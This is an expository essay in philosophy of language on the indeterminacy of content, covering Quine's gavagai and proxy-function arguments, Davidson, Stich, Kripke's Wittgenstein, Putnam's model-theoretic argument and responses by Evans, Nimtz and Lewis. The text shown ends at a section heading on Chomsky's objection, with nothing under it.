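# Indeterminacy of content: the arguments of Quine, Stich, Davidson and Kripke's Wittgenstein

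## What would it mean for a thought or sentence to lack definite content?

The indeterminacy of content is the thesis that no fact makes a sentence or a thought mean one thing rather than another. W. V. O. Quine argued for it in 1960, in a discussion of translation. Stephen Stich, Donald Davidson and Saul Kripke (in his reading of Wittgenstein) later challenged the ordinary picture of meaning in other ways. Some philosophers have concluded from such arguments that nothing has content, or that remarks about what people mean and believe do not state facts. Whether the arguments support such drastic conclusions depends on what each would establish if it were sound, which varies considerably.

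The encyclopedia entry *Content, Mental* uses the example "Arabella believes that the cat is crying". The verb gives the type of mental state, and the clause after "that" gives the state's content, which is what Arabella believes. If she instead hoped or feared that the cat was crying, her attitude would be different but the content would be the same. Philosophers therefore call beliefs, hopes, fears and desires propositional attitudes, which are mental states that have a content.

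Arabella's belief that the cat is crying is true if the cat is crying and false if it is not. A belief's truth condition is how things must be for the belief to be true. Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for. "The cat" here stands for one particular animal. If it stood for the cat next door, the truth condition would change, because a different animal would have to be crying. Sentences with quite different words can share a truth condition. Miraglia (1995) observes in *A Note on Truth, Deflationism and Irrealism* that the Italian sentence "la neve è bianca" has the same truth condition as "snow is white".

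There may be more to content than truth conditions. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, imagines someone translating a foreign mathematics textbook by rendering every proposition in it as "Three plus eight equals eleven". Mathematical truths hold however the world happens to be, so in one sense this translator gets every truth condition right, but the translation is useless. Most of the dispute still concerns truth conditions, with good reason. Any content, however finely described, determines a truth condition, so if there is no fact about a sentence's truth condition, there is no fact about its content either.

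Content also seems to have several features at once, which is part of why it looks puzzling. *Content, Mental* lists four. Arabella's belief is about an animal in the world, she ought to hold it only if the cat is crying, it causes her to feed the cat, and she knows what she believes without having to investigate herself. It is hard to think of anything in physics or biology that has all four features.

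Wright (1993), in *Eliminative Materialism*, thinks that we cannot give up definite contents for thoughts and keep them for sentences. Words have their meanings by convention, and conventions consist in the beliefs and intentions of the people who follow them, so if there are no facts about what people believe, it is hard to see how there could be facts about what their words mean. Doubts about content also extend to belief itself, since we identify a belief partly by its content.

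### Indeterminate, or just unclear

A sentence can be unclear without being indeterminate in the sense at issue. "I'll meet you at the bank" is ambiguous because "bank" has two meanings, but each is definite enough, and the speaker normally has one of them in mind. "He is bald" is vague. If a man's hair is thinning, perhaps nothing settles whether the sentence is true of him, but "bald" is plainly true of some people and false of others, and nobody supposes that it might equally well mean "tall". A remark in Hungarian may be unclear to a listener only because he doesn't know the language, and someone who does can tell him what it means.

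Underdetermination is easy to confuse with indeterminacy. Suppose two scholars decipher a lost script from a few dozen tablets. Their decipherments conflict, but each fits every tablet, and no more tablets turn up. The evidence then underdetermines the choice between the two decipherments. Yet the scribe presumably meant something definite, such as grain rather than wool, and one of the scholars may well be right even if no one ever knows it.

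Now suppose the scribe were alive, and the scholars could observe everything he says and does, and everything he would say and do in other circumstances. If both decipherments still fit, and no further fact about him favours either, then his words are indeterminate in content, and there is no right answer for the scholars to find. For this reason, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's scepticism as "not epistemological but constitutive".

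Indeterminacy can be large or small. Bostrom distinguishes cases where rival translations assign radically different truth conditions from indeterminacy in the fine detail, such as whether "That is a reindeer" applies to exactly the same borderline animals each time someone says it. Indeterminacy in the fine detail is a problem for the strict notion of sameness of meaning that some philosophers want in logic, but an ordinary speaker could live with it. Bostrom thinks that indeterminacy comes in degrees and that the actual degree is probably not very high. So the question of whether content is determinate may not have a yes-or-no answer, and showing that what a speaker means is somewhat indeterminate does not show that she might as well mean anything.

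### Why physical facts come into it

The inference from "the evidence does not settle what content a thought or sentence has" to "there is no fact about what content it has" needs a justification. Many philosophers justify it by holding that content *supervenes* on the physical. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, gives the standard definition: one set of properties supervenes on another when any two things that differ in the first set must also differ in the second. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the example of temperature. The average kinetic energy of a body's molecules fixes its temperature, so two bodies with the same average kinetic energy must have the same temperature. If content supervenes on the physical, then two people who are physically alike cannot differ in what they believe.

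Two people count as physically alike here only if their surroundings are alike as well as their brains. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, though it looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical composition. In Putnam's view, someone there with a brain just like Arabella's who said "Water is wet" would be talking about that other liquid, so the two thoughts would have different truth conditions. Many philosophers accept this, and it means that if content depends on physical facts at all, it depends partly on facts outside the thinker's body.

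If content supervenes on the physical, then, as Boghossian points out, for every content that a state has, some physical property guarantees that it has that content. So if the physical facts do *not* guarantee that a sentence means one thing rather than another, it is not a fact that it does. Quine similarly held that either the physical facts fix the facts about a subject or there are no facts about it. In the case of meaning, he took the relevant physical facts to be a speaker's dispositions to observable behaviour (what she would say and do in given circumstances, whether or not they arise). An opponent can therefore grant that behaviour leaves rival translations open and still resist his conclusion, either by arguing that other physical facts matter too or by rejecting supervenience.

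Jerry Fodor, who believed firmly in the reality of content, gave a widely influential reason to accept supervenience. He expected that physicists' finished list of the ultimate properties of things would include spin and charge but not being *about* something. He concluded, "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else." Boghossian objects that this begs the question, since Fodor assumes that whatever is real must either be on the physicists' list or depend on what is. Boghossian contrasts this case with morality, where anyone who understands moral words can see that two acts alike in every non-moral respect cannot differ in whether they are wrong. Understanding the word "belief" does not similarly enable anyone to see that beliefs depend on physical facts.

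That complaint against Fodor's passage is fair, but it does not refute supervenience. Littlejohn (2009), in *Content and Justification*, a review of Boghossian's collected papers, notes that one can argue for supervenience separately, from the fact that mental states have effects. Arabella's belief gets her to open a tin, which is a physical event. If her belief could vary while everything physical stayed the same, it is hard to see how what she believed could have affected what her hands did. This seems to me the better argument, but it supports dependence on physical facts in general, including facts about brains and surroundings. Someone who argues from behaviour alone needs a narrower claim and a further reason for it.

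Supervenience is also weaker than reduction. Checkmates occur on wooden boards, on screens and in games played by post, so no description in the language of physics picks out all and only the checkmates. But if two games were physically alike in every respect, including the players and their history, one could hardly end in checkmate while the other did not.

### The four arguments

Quine claims that content is *indeterminate*. On his view, conflicting translations of a speaker's words fit everything she does or would do, and no further fact makes one of them correct. The translations can conflict even over whether one of her words stands for rabbits or for parts of rabbits.

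Stich argues that content is *holistic*, meaning that the content of a person's belief depends on many of her other beliefs. Since people differ in their other beliefs, it is doubtful that two people ever believe quite the same thing, or that a science of the mind could sort beliefs by content.

Davidson argues that content is *irreducible*, meaning that we can't explain in physical terms what it is to believe or mean something. His reason is that an interpreter can work out what a person thinks only by assuming that she is largely rational and largely right, and nothing in physics corresponds to those standards.

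Kripke found in Wittgenstein an argument that a fact about meaning would have to be *queer*. Philosophers credit it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein", since Kripke did not quite put it forward as his own view or as Wittgenstein's. If someone means addition by "plus", and not some other function that agrees with addition on every sum she has met so far, then something about her must settle the right answer to endlessly many sums she has never considered. Nothing in her past use of the word or in her dispositions seems able to do that. The word "queer" recalls J. L. Mackie's 1977 "argument from queerness" against objective moral values, an argument the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as one of the standard objections to realism.

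These claims are distinct. A football club's place in the league depends on every other club's results, but it can still be exactly fourth. Likewise, content could be as holistic as Stich supposes and still be definite. It could also be irreducible and definite, as checkmate is. To conclude from holism that content is unreal, one has to add that real content must be something that different people can share or that science can use. To conclude it from irreducibility, one has to add that whatever is real reduces to the physical. Some philosophers do add this, but as *Content, Mental* says, nothing dire strictly follows if content resists reduction, because the connections between content and the properties that science studies may just be too complicated or unsystematic for anyone to make out. Quine and Kripke's Wittgenstein need no such additional premise, since they deny from the start that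 there is a fact about what someone means.

Ludwig (1993) complains in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?* that philosophers use the word "holism" for several doctrines, and doubts that Quine and Davidson held the ones their critics attack under that name.

Davidson agreed with Quine that rival interpretations of a speaker can be equally good, but he did not think content unreal. In a remark that George (2004) uses as an epigraph in *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents*, Davidson says that Quine stressed indeterminacy to wean philosophers from "the myth of meanings", and that once weaned, they can ask what stays the same across all the acceptable interpretations. Those constants are the facts of the matter. Similarly, if one map measures longitude from Greenwich and another from Paris, they give every town a different number, and no fact makes Greenwich the true zero, but they agree about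 how far apart the towns are.

### Realism and irrealism

Irrealism about content is the view that words such as "means" and "believes that" don't stand for any real properties. Boghossian (1990) says in *The status of content* that people generally arrive at irrealism about a subject by combining an account of what its central words would have to stand for with a conception of what sorts of property the world can contain. If no property of those sorts fits the account, they conclude that the words stand for nothing. For instance, an irrealist about content might hold that meaning addition would have to be a state that settles infinitely many answers, and that the world contains only finite creatures with finite dispositions. A critic can dispute either the account of the words or the conception of the world.

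Irrealism about content comes in two forms, error theory and non-factualism. An error theorist holds that sentences such as "Arabella believes that the cat is crying" are meant to state facts but never do, because nothing has content. A non-factualist holds that such sentences are not meant to state facts but have some other function, which they may serve well. Wright compares two reactions to the thought that there are no moral facts. Mackie decided that ordinary moral thinking is one large mistake, while others decided that moral judgements are not meant to describe anything.

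People often object to irrealism about content that nobody could do without talk of belief and meaning. This has some force against an error theorist who wants to abolish such talk. Wright argues that it has none against a non-factualist, who is happy to keep it, and that being unable to give up a way of speaking doesn't show that it describes something real, here or in ethics. Boghossian argues more ambitiously that both forms of irrealism about content are incoherent, though Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism about Content*, replies that arguments of this type beg the question.

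Realists hold that there are facts about content, but they disagree about what those facts are like. Fodor wanted to show that they are physical facts under another description. Boghossian favours what Littlejohn calls robust realism, on which facts about meaning do not depend on anyone's judgement and do not reduce to facts of any other kind. Robust realists accept this irreducibility as a feature of content, whereas some philosophers treat it as a reason to deny that content is real. But as Littlejohn remarks, Boghossian says little about how a robust realist avoids the difficulties he raises for everyone else.

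## Can everything a speaker does settle what her words refer to?

Quine's case for the indeterminacy of content starts with single words such as "rabbit". As Stich points out in *Dissonant Notes on the Theory of Reference*, Quine thinks that a speaker's behaviour leaves reference as unclear as meaning. If he is right, we can't avoid the problem by giving up on meanings and relying on reference alone, even though the relation between a word and a thing looks more solid.

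### Translating from scratch

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. She can observe only what the speakers say and do and what happens around them. He calls her task radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a man says "Gavagai", and she tentatively translates this as "Rabbit", a one-word sentence meaning "There's a rabbit".

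The linguist can't get far just by listening. Suppose the language has three one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". People utter them one at a time, so she can't learn by listening that a man who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". She has to put sentences to him and see whether he accepts them.

To do that, she needs to recognise yes and no. Gestures are a poor guide, since a Turk's are nearly the reverse of an English speaker's. Suppose she keeps hearing "Evet" and "Yok" in answer to her questions, and guesses that one means yes and the other no. To find out which is which, she can repeat back to the man things he has just volunteered. If he generally answers "Evet", then "Evet" is probably yes. If she has guessed wrong, her later translations will go badly and she can start again.

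She also needs to know what prompts his answer. If she asks whether a certain person is away tracking a giraffe, he may say yes all day, whatever is in front of him. To show that a rabbit prompts his yes to "Gavagai?", she can present a scene without a rabbit, ask, and get a no, then present a scene with one, ask again, and get a yes. Quine uses this test to define stimulus meaning. A stimulation belongs to the *affirmative stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for a given speaker at a given time, if he would dissent from the sentence after some other stimulation and then assent to it after this one. The negative stimulus meaning is defined the same way with assent and dissent exchanged, and the stimulus meaning is the pair.

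A stimulation is a pattern of sensory input, such as the light that reaches someone's eyes over a few seconds. Quine speaks of stimulations rather than rabbits because a speaker would also say yes to a good enough fake, and might not answer when shown a real rabbit in bad light. Since the definition concerns the speaker's dispositions, it also covers stimulations that never occur.

Even "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" won't prompt assent in exactly the same circumstances. The man may say yes to a rustle in the grass because he saw rabbits there earlier. He may recognise distant rabbits by a fly that hovers around them, which the linguist has never heard of. He may say no with the rabbit's ears in plain view, because he thinks she is asking whether he has a clear shot. Quine's linguist accepts such discrepancies and looks for a close fit. How close a fit she can get depends on the sentence. Nearly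 everyone would assent to "Red" in the same circumstances, and assent to "Rabbit" varies only slightly more, but two people shown the same man's face will agree about "Bachelor" only if they know the same things about him. Quine calls sentences like "Red" and "Rabbit" observation sentences. Translators have to start with them, and he thinks children do too.

Quine later changed one part of this account. Two people have no nerve endings in common, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to undergo the same stimulation. Davidson proposed treating the stimulus as the nearest cause the two people share, such as the rabbit. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) preferred to keep each speaker's stimulations private. The linguist puts herself in the man's place, tries saying "Gavagai" where she would have said "Rabbit", and looks for signs of approval. The change hardly affects the argument about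 reference, which depends only on her and the man agreeing on when to say "Gavagai".

### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

If they agree perfectly, she has translated a sentence, but this does not show that the word "gavagai" refers to rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on its owner, and a rabbit stage, which is a brief slice of a rabbit's life. A man whose word applied to rabbit parts or rabbit stages would say "Gavagai" on exactly the same occasions. Quine adds other candidates, such as the single scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world.

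Pointing will not separate the candidates, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and at its present stage. Asking about sameness will not separate them either, because the question depends on how the linguist translates "is the same as". Suppose she points to the ear and then to the foot, and asks in the man's language, "Is this gavagai the same as that one?" If he says yes, he seems not to be talking about parts, since an ear is not a foot. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the expression she takes to mean "is the same as" could instead mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then a man who was talking about parts would also say yes. Counting does not help, even though one rabbit has many parts, because the linguist can change her translation of the number words along with the rest.

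| What the linguist asks, with one rabbit in view | If "gavagai" refers to rabbits | If "gavagai" refers to undetached rabbit parts | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gavagai?" | Is a rabbit there? | Is an undetached rabbit part there? | Yes |
| "Is this gavagai the same as that one?" (ear, then foot) | Is this the same rabbit as that? | Is this part of the same rabbit as that? | Yes |
| "Are there two gavagais?" | Are there two rabbits? | Are there parts of two different rabbits? | No |

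Quine thought that the linguist has to settle the words for sameness, number and plurals together with the nouns, and can adjust either group to suit a change in the other. He found an example in Japanese, where the phrase for "five oxen" contains a numeral, a noun, and a classifier, a short word used in counting animals. One can take the noun to mean "ox" and attach the classifier to the numeral, so that together they are a special way of saying "five" for animals. Or one can take the noun to be like the English "cattle", which does not by itself mark off one animal from the next, and treat the classifier like "head of" in "five head of cattle". The whole phrase means the same either way. Quine held that there is "no question of right and wrong" between the two analyses (*Quine's indeterminacies*, 2013).

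### White tails and brown rabbits

Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part" fails once we look at how the noun combines with other words. If "gavagai" applies to rabbit parts, then the white tail of a brown rabbit is a white gavagai. Yet the speakers would presumably say that there is no white gavagai there, and would accept "white gavagai" only when the animal as a whole is white. We would expect this if they are talking about rabbits.

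Someone who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part" can answer by changing another translation. He can say that the word for "white", when used with "gavagai", applies to any part of a white rabbit. It then applies to a white rabbit's pink nose but not to a brown rabbit's white tail. However, the speakers also call tails, stones and clouds white, and there the word has to mean simply white. He therefore needs two rules each for "white", "fat" and "muddy", where the ordinary translation needs one.

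In 1993, Jerry Fodor used the word "and" to press an objection of this general kind. Quine allows the linguist to identify some logical words from assent and dissent alone. For instance, a speaker accepts two sentences joined by "and" exactly when he accepts both. But this test applies to "and" between whole sentences. In "Some gavagai is white and furry", the word joins two predicates, and the sentence requires that the same thing be both white and furry. The objection therefore relies again on sameness, which Quine's opponent was not entitled to assume.

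Christopher Hookway defended Quine by arguing that, whatever test a critic proposes, someone can make a rival translation pass it by changing how further words are translated. The result may be complicated and unnatural, but that does not prove it wrong. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, complains that this literature lacks detail. The complaint matters here because it is easier to assume that a suitable change always exists than to write out rules for a large part of a language and check that they work.

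Hookway may be right if a translation only has to fit what speakers would say, but Evans wanted it also to explain how they understand new combinations of words. A man who has learned "white" from clouds and "gavagai" from rabbits can understand "white gavagai" the first time he hears it. We would expect this if he learned one rule for "white" and applies it everywhere, but it is hard to see when he would have learned a special rule for rabbit parts. So if there are facts about what a speaker has learned beyond his dispositions to assent and dissent, they seem to favour translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" rather than "rabbit part".

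Quine denies that such facts bear on meaning. In *Pursuit of Truth*, he argues that each of us learns language by observing how other people speak and having them correct our own attempts, so linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what observable behaviour reveals. This conclusion does not follow. Children have only behaviour to learn from, which shows that behaviour is enough for a creature with a child's brain to learn a language. But what the child ends up with may be more definite than the evidence she learned it from.

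### What two-year-olds do with a new word

In Quine's account of how children come to refer to things, a very young child meets a ball again much as she feels the sunshine again. The question whether it is the same ball or one just like it makes no sense for her until she has learned more language. Quine knew that infants expect a moving object to reappear after it passes behind a screen, but he thought this showed only that they expect a present feature to continue, not that they have the idea of an object that is temporarily out of sight.

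In 1991 the psychologists Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke tested a related idea, that children get the distinction between objects and substances from the grammar of their language. English marks the distinction fairly clearly, since we say "a cup" and "two cups" but "some sand". In the first two of their three experiments, two-year-olds heard a made-up word for something unfamiliar, either a solid object or a non-solid substance arranged in a particular shape. The children then chose which of two other samples the word applied to. One matched the original in shape and number but was made of a different material, while the other was the same material in a different shape and number of pieces.

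When the experimenter had used the new word for a solid object, the children tended to match by shape and number. When the word was for a substance, they ignored shape and number and matched by material. The results were the same whether or not a child had already mastered the grammar of words like "cup" and "sand", and whether or not the experimenter's sentence gave a grammatical clue. In the third experiment the children heard no new word, and their choices did not follow the same pattern, so a general preference for one sort of match cannot explain the results.

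This is good evidence against Quine's account of development, since two-year-olds apparently take a new word for a solid thing to apply to whole things of that kind before they have mastered the grammar he thought they needed. It does not refute his thesis about reference, because a child who chooses the whole object has also chosen something with undetached parts and a present stage. Her choice is a form of assent, and any translation that fits her assents will fit it. The loose pieces of material do not rule out the rival translation, because they are detached and that translation was about parts that are still attached.

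The experiment supports a conclusion about reference only if how a child thinks of what she sees helps determine what her words refer to. Most psychologists would find this premise too obvious to state. Quine could reply that a psychologist who describes the child as thinking of objects is doing what the linguist does when he translates a word as "rabbit". A translator, he says, "is bound to impose about as much as he discovers". But the experimenters did discover something, since the children could have treated solid objects and substances alike.

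### Changing every word at once

Quine came to rely on a more general argument that does not involve parts or stages. He starts with a *proxy function*, which assigns each object another object as its proxy, with no two objects sharing a proxy. He then reinterprets every word to be about the proxies.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy are sitting round a table. Bob is on Ann's left, Cy is on Bob's, and Ann is on Cy's. Ann and Bob are asleep and Cy is awake. Take a language with three names and one predicate, "is asleep", and let each person's proxy be the person on his or her left. On the new interpretation, "Ann" refers to Bob, "Bob" refers to Cy, and "Cy" refers to Ann. The predicate has to change to match, so "is asleep" now applies to anyone whose right-hand neighbour is asleep.

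| Sentence | Usual interpretation | New interpretation | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ann is asleep" | Ann is asleep | Bob's right-hand neighbour (Ann) is asleep | True |
| "Bob is asleep" | Bob is asleep | Cy's right-hand neighbour (Bob) is asleep | True |
| "Cy is asleep" | Cy is asleep | Ann's right-hand neighbour (Cy) is asleep | False |

Every other sentence of the language also has the same truth value on both interpretations. The truth of sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" depends on the truth of these three. "Someone is asleep" is true on both interpretations, and "Everyone is asleep" is false on both. "Exactly two people are asleep" stays true because the predicate still applies to two people, though not the same two. "Ann is Bob" stays false because the names still refer to different people.

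Let *f*(*x*) be the proxy of *x*. On the new interpretation, a name that used to refer to *a* refers to *f*(*a*), and a predicate that used to apply to the *F*s applies to the proxies of the *F*s. So "*a* is *F*" is true exactly when *f*(*a*) is the proxy of some *F*. Since only *a* has *f*(*a*) as its proxy, this holds exactly when *a* is *F*. The argument would fail if two objects could share a proxy. If Bob were the proxy of both Ann and Cy, "Cy is asleep" would be true whenever Ann was asleep, even if Cy was awake.

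Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, points out that an interpretation must preserve more than actual truth values. People say "It's raining" on some occasions and not on others, so an interpretation must preserve truth conditions, giving each sentence the right truth value in every possible situation. The example passes this test. If Cy nods off, "Cy is asleep" becomes true on the usual interpretation, and it becomes true on the new one too, because Ann now has a sleeping neighbour on her right.

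Davidson's example works in the same way. Let "Rome" refer to the area a hundred miles south of Rome, and let "is a city in Italy" apply to any area a hundred miles south of a city in Italy. "Rome is a city in Italy" is then true under the same conditions as before. Quine goes further and lets the name of a cat, "Tabitha", refer to the whole universe apart from the cat. He grants that such a swap would be pointless. He says that human beings begin by thinking about bodies because of similarities they are born able to perceive. He claims only that no observation could count against the swap.

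Evans's objection does not work against proxy functions. The gavagai example required special adjustments to "same" and "two" because a rabbit has many parts, so no proxy function pairs rabbits with rabbit parts one to one. With a proxy function, as Nimtz notes, the logical words keep their usual meanings. "White" needs only one rule, which is that it applies to the proxy of anything white, whether that thing is a rabbit, a tail or a stone.

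Hilary Putnam devised a version in which the reinterpretation depends on how things are. His example is the sentence "A cat is on a mat", in which "on" keeps its usual meaning.

- If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees.
- If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words apply to their usual objects.
- If no cat is on a mat, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to quarks.

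In the first case the sentence is true, because a cherry is on a tree. In the second it is true because a cat is on a mat. In the third it is false, because no cherry is on a quark. So the sentence has its normal truth value in every possible circumstance. But the first case is the actual one, so in the actual world "cat" refers to cherries.

Putnam's *model-theoretic argument* applies the idea to everything we believe. A model of a theory is an interpretation that makes all its sentences true, and a theory that has one model generally has many. Quine cites a strengthened form of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, by which one can reinterpret a suitably formulated theory so that it is only about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, while its true sentences stay true. Putnam imagines an ideal theory, which is consistent and agrees with every observation anyone could make. If the world contains enough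 things, there are many ways of matching the theory's words to them that make the theory true. A realist who thinks that even an ideal theory might be false has to say what makes one of these matchings the intended one.

### Ruling out the strange interpretations

Nimtz points out that if proxy functions show that reference is indeterminate, a speaker who calls Gene Kelly the greatest dancer ever is no more talking about Gene Kelly than about Mount Everest. But he thinks most proxy functions conflict with facts about behaviour that Quine and Davidson accept.

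Nimtz starts by observing that what people say often depends on their situation, as with "It's raining" but not "Tigers are carnivores". A tiger and its proxy must therefore always occur in the same situations, which excludes numbers and "everything except the tiger". People also respond to particular parts of a situation. A hiker who shouts "A tiger!" is reacting to the region that the tiger occupies, so the proxy must be in that region, which excludes the tiger's shadow. Nimtz then argues that if a speaker's behaviour is much the same each time, the word should apply to the same kind of thing each time. It should not apply to a whisker on Monday and a nose on Tuesday, and by the same reasoning "cat" cannot switch between cats and cherries as in Putnam's example. Finally, proxies must be able to have effects if the originals can, which excludes a tiger's centre of gravity because it does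 not cause anyone to shout. Few proxies remain besides the tiger's surface and its texture. Nimtz concludes that reference is at worst a little blurred.

The early steps are weaker than they look. People stop saying "Tiger!" when the tiger goes away, but they would do the same if the word referred to everything except the tiger and the predicates had changed to match, because the sentence would stop being true at the same moment. To rule out this strange interpretation, Nimtz needs the principle that when part of a scene prompts a word, the word refers to something in that part. Davidson could hardly object, since he held that in the simplest cases words refer to what causes them. But Quine could, because he thought that the light from the rabbit prompts the sentence and that this leaves open which object the word inside it refers to. So the argument is more effective against Davidson than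 against Quine.

Many philosophers would adopt that principle and say that reference depends on causes. "Rabbit" refers to rabbits because rabbits have typically caused people to use it. This excludes numbers as referents, and it fits the common-sense thought that we can talk about things because we have had dealings with them. But it may not exclude a tiger's surface as the referent of "tiger". When a tiger makes someone shout, its surface reflects the light that reaches his eyes, and whether the surface counts as a separate cause depends on how finely we distinguish causes. Nimtz observes that Quine and Davidson distinguish them coarsely, so neither can use causation to decide between the tiger and its surface.

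Putnam replies that causal theories of reference are "just more theory". If someone adds to our beliefs the sentence "A word refers to whatever typically causes its use", we can reinterpret that sentence too. We can take "causes" to stand for a relation that holds between the proxies of things whenever causation holds between the things themselves, and change "refers" accordingly. The sentence then comes out true on the strange interpretation, so adding it to the theory rules nothing out.

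Michael Devitt and David Lewis replied that Putnam misunderstands what a causal theorist claims. She claims that causation itself determines reference, whatever anyone says about causation, and not that reference is determined by our having to make a certain sentence about causation true. If a locksmith says that a key opens a door because of its shape, a philosopher can reinterpret his word "shape", but the key will still open the door. This reply seems right, and it means that the permutation argument alone cannot refute a causal theory, though it does not show that any causal theory is true. Putnam also suspected that what counts as *the* cause of something depends on what we want explained. If it does, causation may not be independent enough of our interests to fix reference by itself.

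Lewis offered a different constraint. He thought that some properties, such as having negative charge, mark real similarities between things, while others, such as being either a cat or a bus with an odd number, do not. Properties that mark real similarities are more *eligible* to be what our words stand for, and the right interpretation of a language best combines eligible properties with a good fit to what speakers say. Philosophers now call this idea reference magnetism. It explains why "is asleep" means being asleep and not having a sleeping neighbour on one's right, since people who are asleep resemble each other in a way that people with sleeping neighbours need not. Fit with use has to count too, because "weed" applies to weeds even though they have little in common except that gardeners don't want them.

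Eligibility helps more with cherries and cosmic leftovers than with Quine's original candidates. Rabbit stages resemble each other about as much as rabbits do, and Lewis himself believed that a rabbit is made up of its stages. His proposal also requires that some things be more similar than others independently of how anyone classifies them. Many people find that plausible, but it is a substantial claim about the world, and someone who accepts only facts about behaviour has no reason to grant it.

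### Reference at home

The permutations apply to English as much as to an unknown language, since Ann and Bob's friends speak English. But it would be odd if a speaker could not say what her own word "rabbit" refers to. Quine answers in *Pursuit of Truth* that reference is relative to a manual of translation, and that within our own language we normally translate each word as itself. Given that manual, "rabbit" refers to rabbits, "whatever they are".

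This lets English speakers go on saying the usual things about reference, but it doesn't provide the relation between words and things that seemed to be missing. A speaker of the reinterpreted English would also say, truly, that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. Nimtz remarks that if reference amounts to no more than such trivialities, the problem of indeterminacy does not arise, and so they cannot solve it.

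The proxy argument leaves the truth condition of every whole sentence unchanged, however strangely "rabbit" is interpreted. Quine later stressed that "Gavagai" translates quite firmly as "There's a rabbit". He had coined the word for a different purpose, and thought it ironic that it had become the symbol of his more ambitious thesis that rival translations can disagree about whole sentences.

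## Can two translations of a whole language disagree and both be right?

Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, argued that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate. Two translators could translate the same foreign sentence differently, one as a true sentence and the other as a false one, without either having made a mistake. Quine called this pressing "from above" because the argument starts with the most theoretical parts of a language and works down towards talk of ordinary things.

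1. We test a scientific theory against observation as a whole, not sentence by sentence.
2. Partly for that reason, two theories can contradict each other and yet fit every observation anyone could make. Call them A and B.
3. A translator can match a foreign physicist's observation sentences with her own. Her translations of his theoretical sentences only have to imply the right observation sentences. Since A and B imply the same ones, a translator who holds A herself can take him to believe A or to believe B.
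4. No physical fact makes one of these translations correct and the other incorrect.
5. Where no physical fact decides a question, there is nothing to be right about. So there is no fact about whether he believes A or B.

The claim in step 1, which philosophers call confirmation holism, is about evidence, and one can accept it without accepting Stich's holism about content. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine imagines some mineralogists who find an unfamiliar pinkish crystal. One of them guesses its chemical composition. From this guess and the chemistry he already accepts, he works out that the crystal should give off hydrogen sulphide when heated above 180°C. Suppose they heat a piece and smell nothing. He will probably drop his guess, but he could keep it without contradiction by blaming the thermometer, deciding that this piece was some other pink mineral, or revising part of the chemistry.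 Each choice leaves him with a different theory that fits what happened.

More evidence might settle that dispute, but some theories about the geometry of space would conflict even if we had all the evidence. Suppose surveyors measure an enormous triangle whose sides are rays of light, and find that its angles add up to slightly more than 180 degrees, which cannot happen in flat space. According to theory A, space is curved and there is no special force. According to theory B, space is flat, but a force bends light and stretches or shrinks every measuring rod, whatever the rod is made of. If the force has the right strength at each place, both theories predict the same measurements. No instrument could detect the force, because the force would distort the instrument too.

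Quine borrows a similar pair of theories from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. In one, space is infinite and bodies keep their size as they move. In the other, space is a finite sphere and bodies shrink as they move away from its centre. A traveller in the finite space would never reach the edge, because her steps would get shorter as she approached it.

### Two manuals for one physicist

Suppose a physicist in the unknown community has a theory of the large triangle. Two translators, who both accept theory A, translate some of his sentences as follows.

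| The physicist's response | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, after the survey | The angles measured more than 180 degrees in total | The angles measured more than 180 degrees in total |
| Always accepts | Space is curved | Space is flat, and a force distorts every rod and ray |
| Always accepts | A rod keeps its length when we carry it about | A rod changes length when we carry it about, but so does everything beside it |
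| Always rejects | A force distorts every rod and ray | Space is curved |

The physicist is consistent under either manual, and his theory fits his measurements. But we can't switch between the manuals. If we translate the second row by the first manual and the fourth row by the second, our translation has him both asserting and denying that space is curved. Quine later put his thesis this way, saying that two manuals may each fit the behaviour of everyone concerned, although alternating between them would give incoherent results.

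The translators cannot find out which theory the physicist holds by asking him, because he will answer in his own language and each manual will translate his answer in its own way. New measurements won't help either, but simplicity might. Quine allows that one theory might give shorter and more direct translations than the other, or that both might need such cumbersome translations that it would be better to credit the physicist with a false theory or no coherent theory. But if both work about equally well, with awkward passages in different places, a translator's choice will depend only on which theory she thought of first.

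It is hard to say whether two complete manuals would ever be so evenly matched. The physicist's word for "curved" presumably also applies to bows and river bends, so the second manual needs a special rule for the word in sentences about space, much as translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part" required a special rule for "white".

Quine admitted that he could give no real example, since nobody will translate an unknown language from scratch twice. He thought well of an artificial example by Edwin Levy, based on measurement in unusual geometries, but less well of one by Gerald Massey. Massey's translator takes each simple sentence to mean its negation, swaps "and" with "or" and "all" with "some", and assumes that people deny the sentences they volunteer. If a man volunteers "It's raining and it's cold", she takes him to be denying that it is either not raining or not cold, which is equivalent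 to asserting that it is raining and cold. Her translations conflict with the normal ones on every sentence. Quine objected that she has no reason to treat what people volunteer as denials.

How much indeterminacy the argument establishes depends on how far observation falls short of settling our theories. Someone who thinks that observation leaves only the most speculative physics unsettled need accept indeterminacy only in translating that physics. Quine believed that observation also leaves claims about ordinary features of ordinary bodies unsettled, but in 1970 he did not try to prove this.

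### Chomsky's objection and Quine's reply

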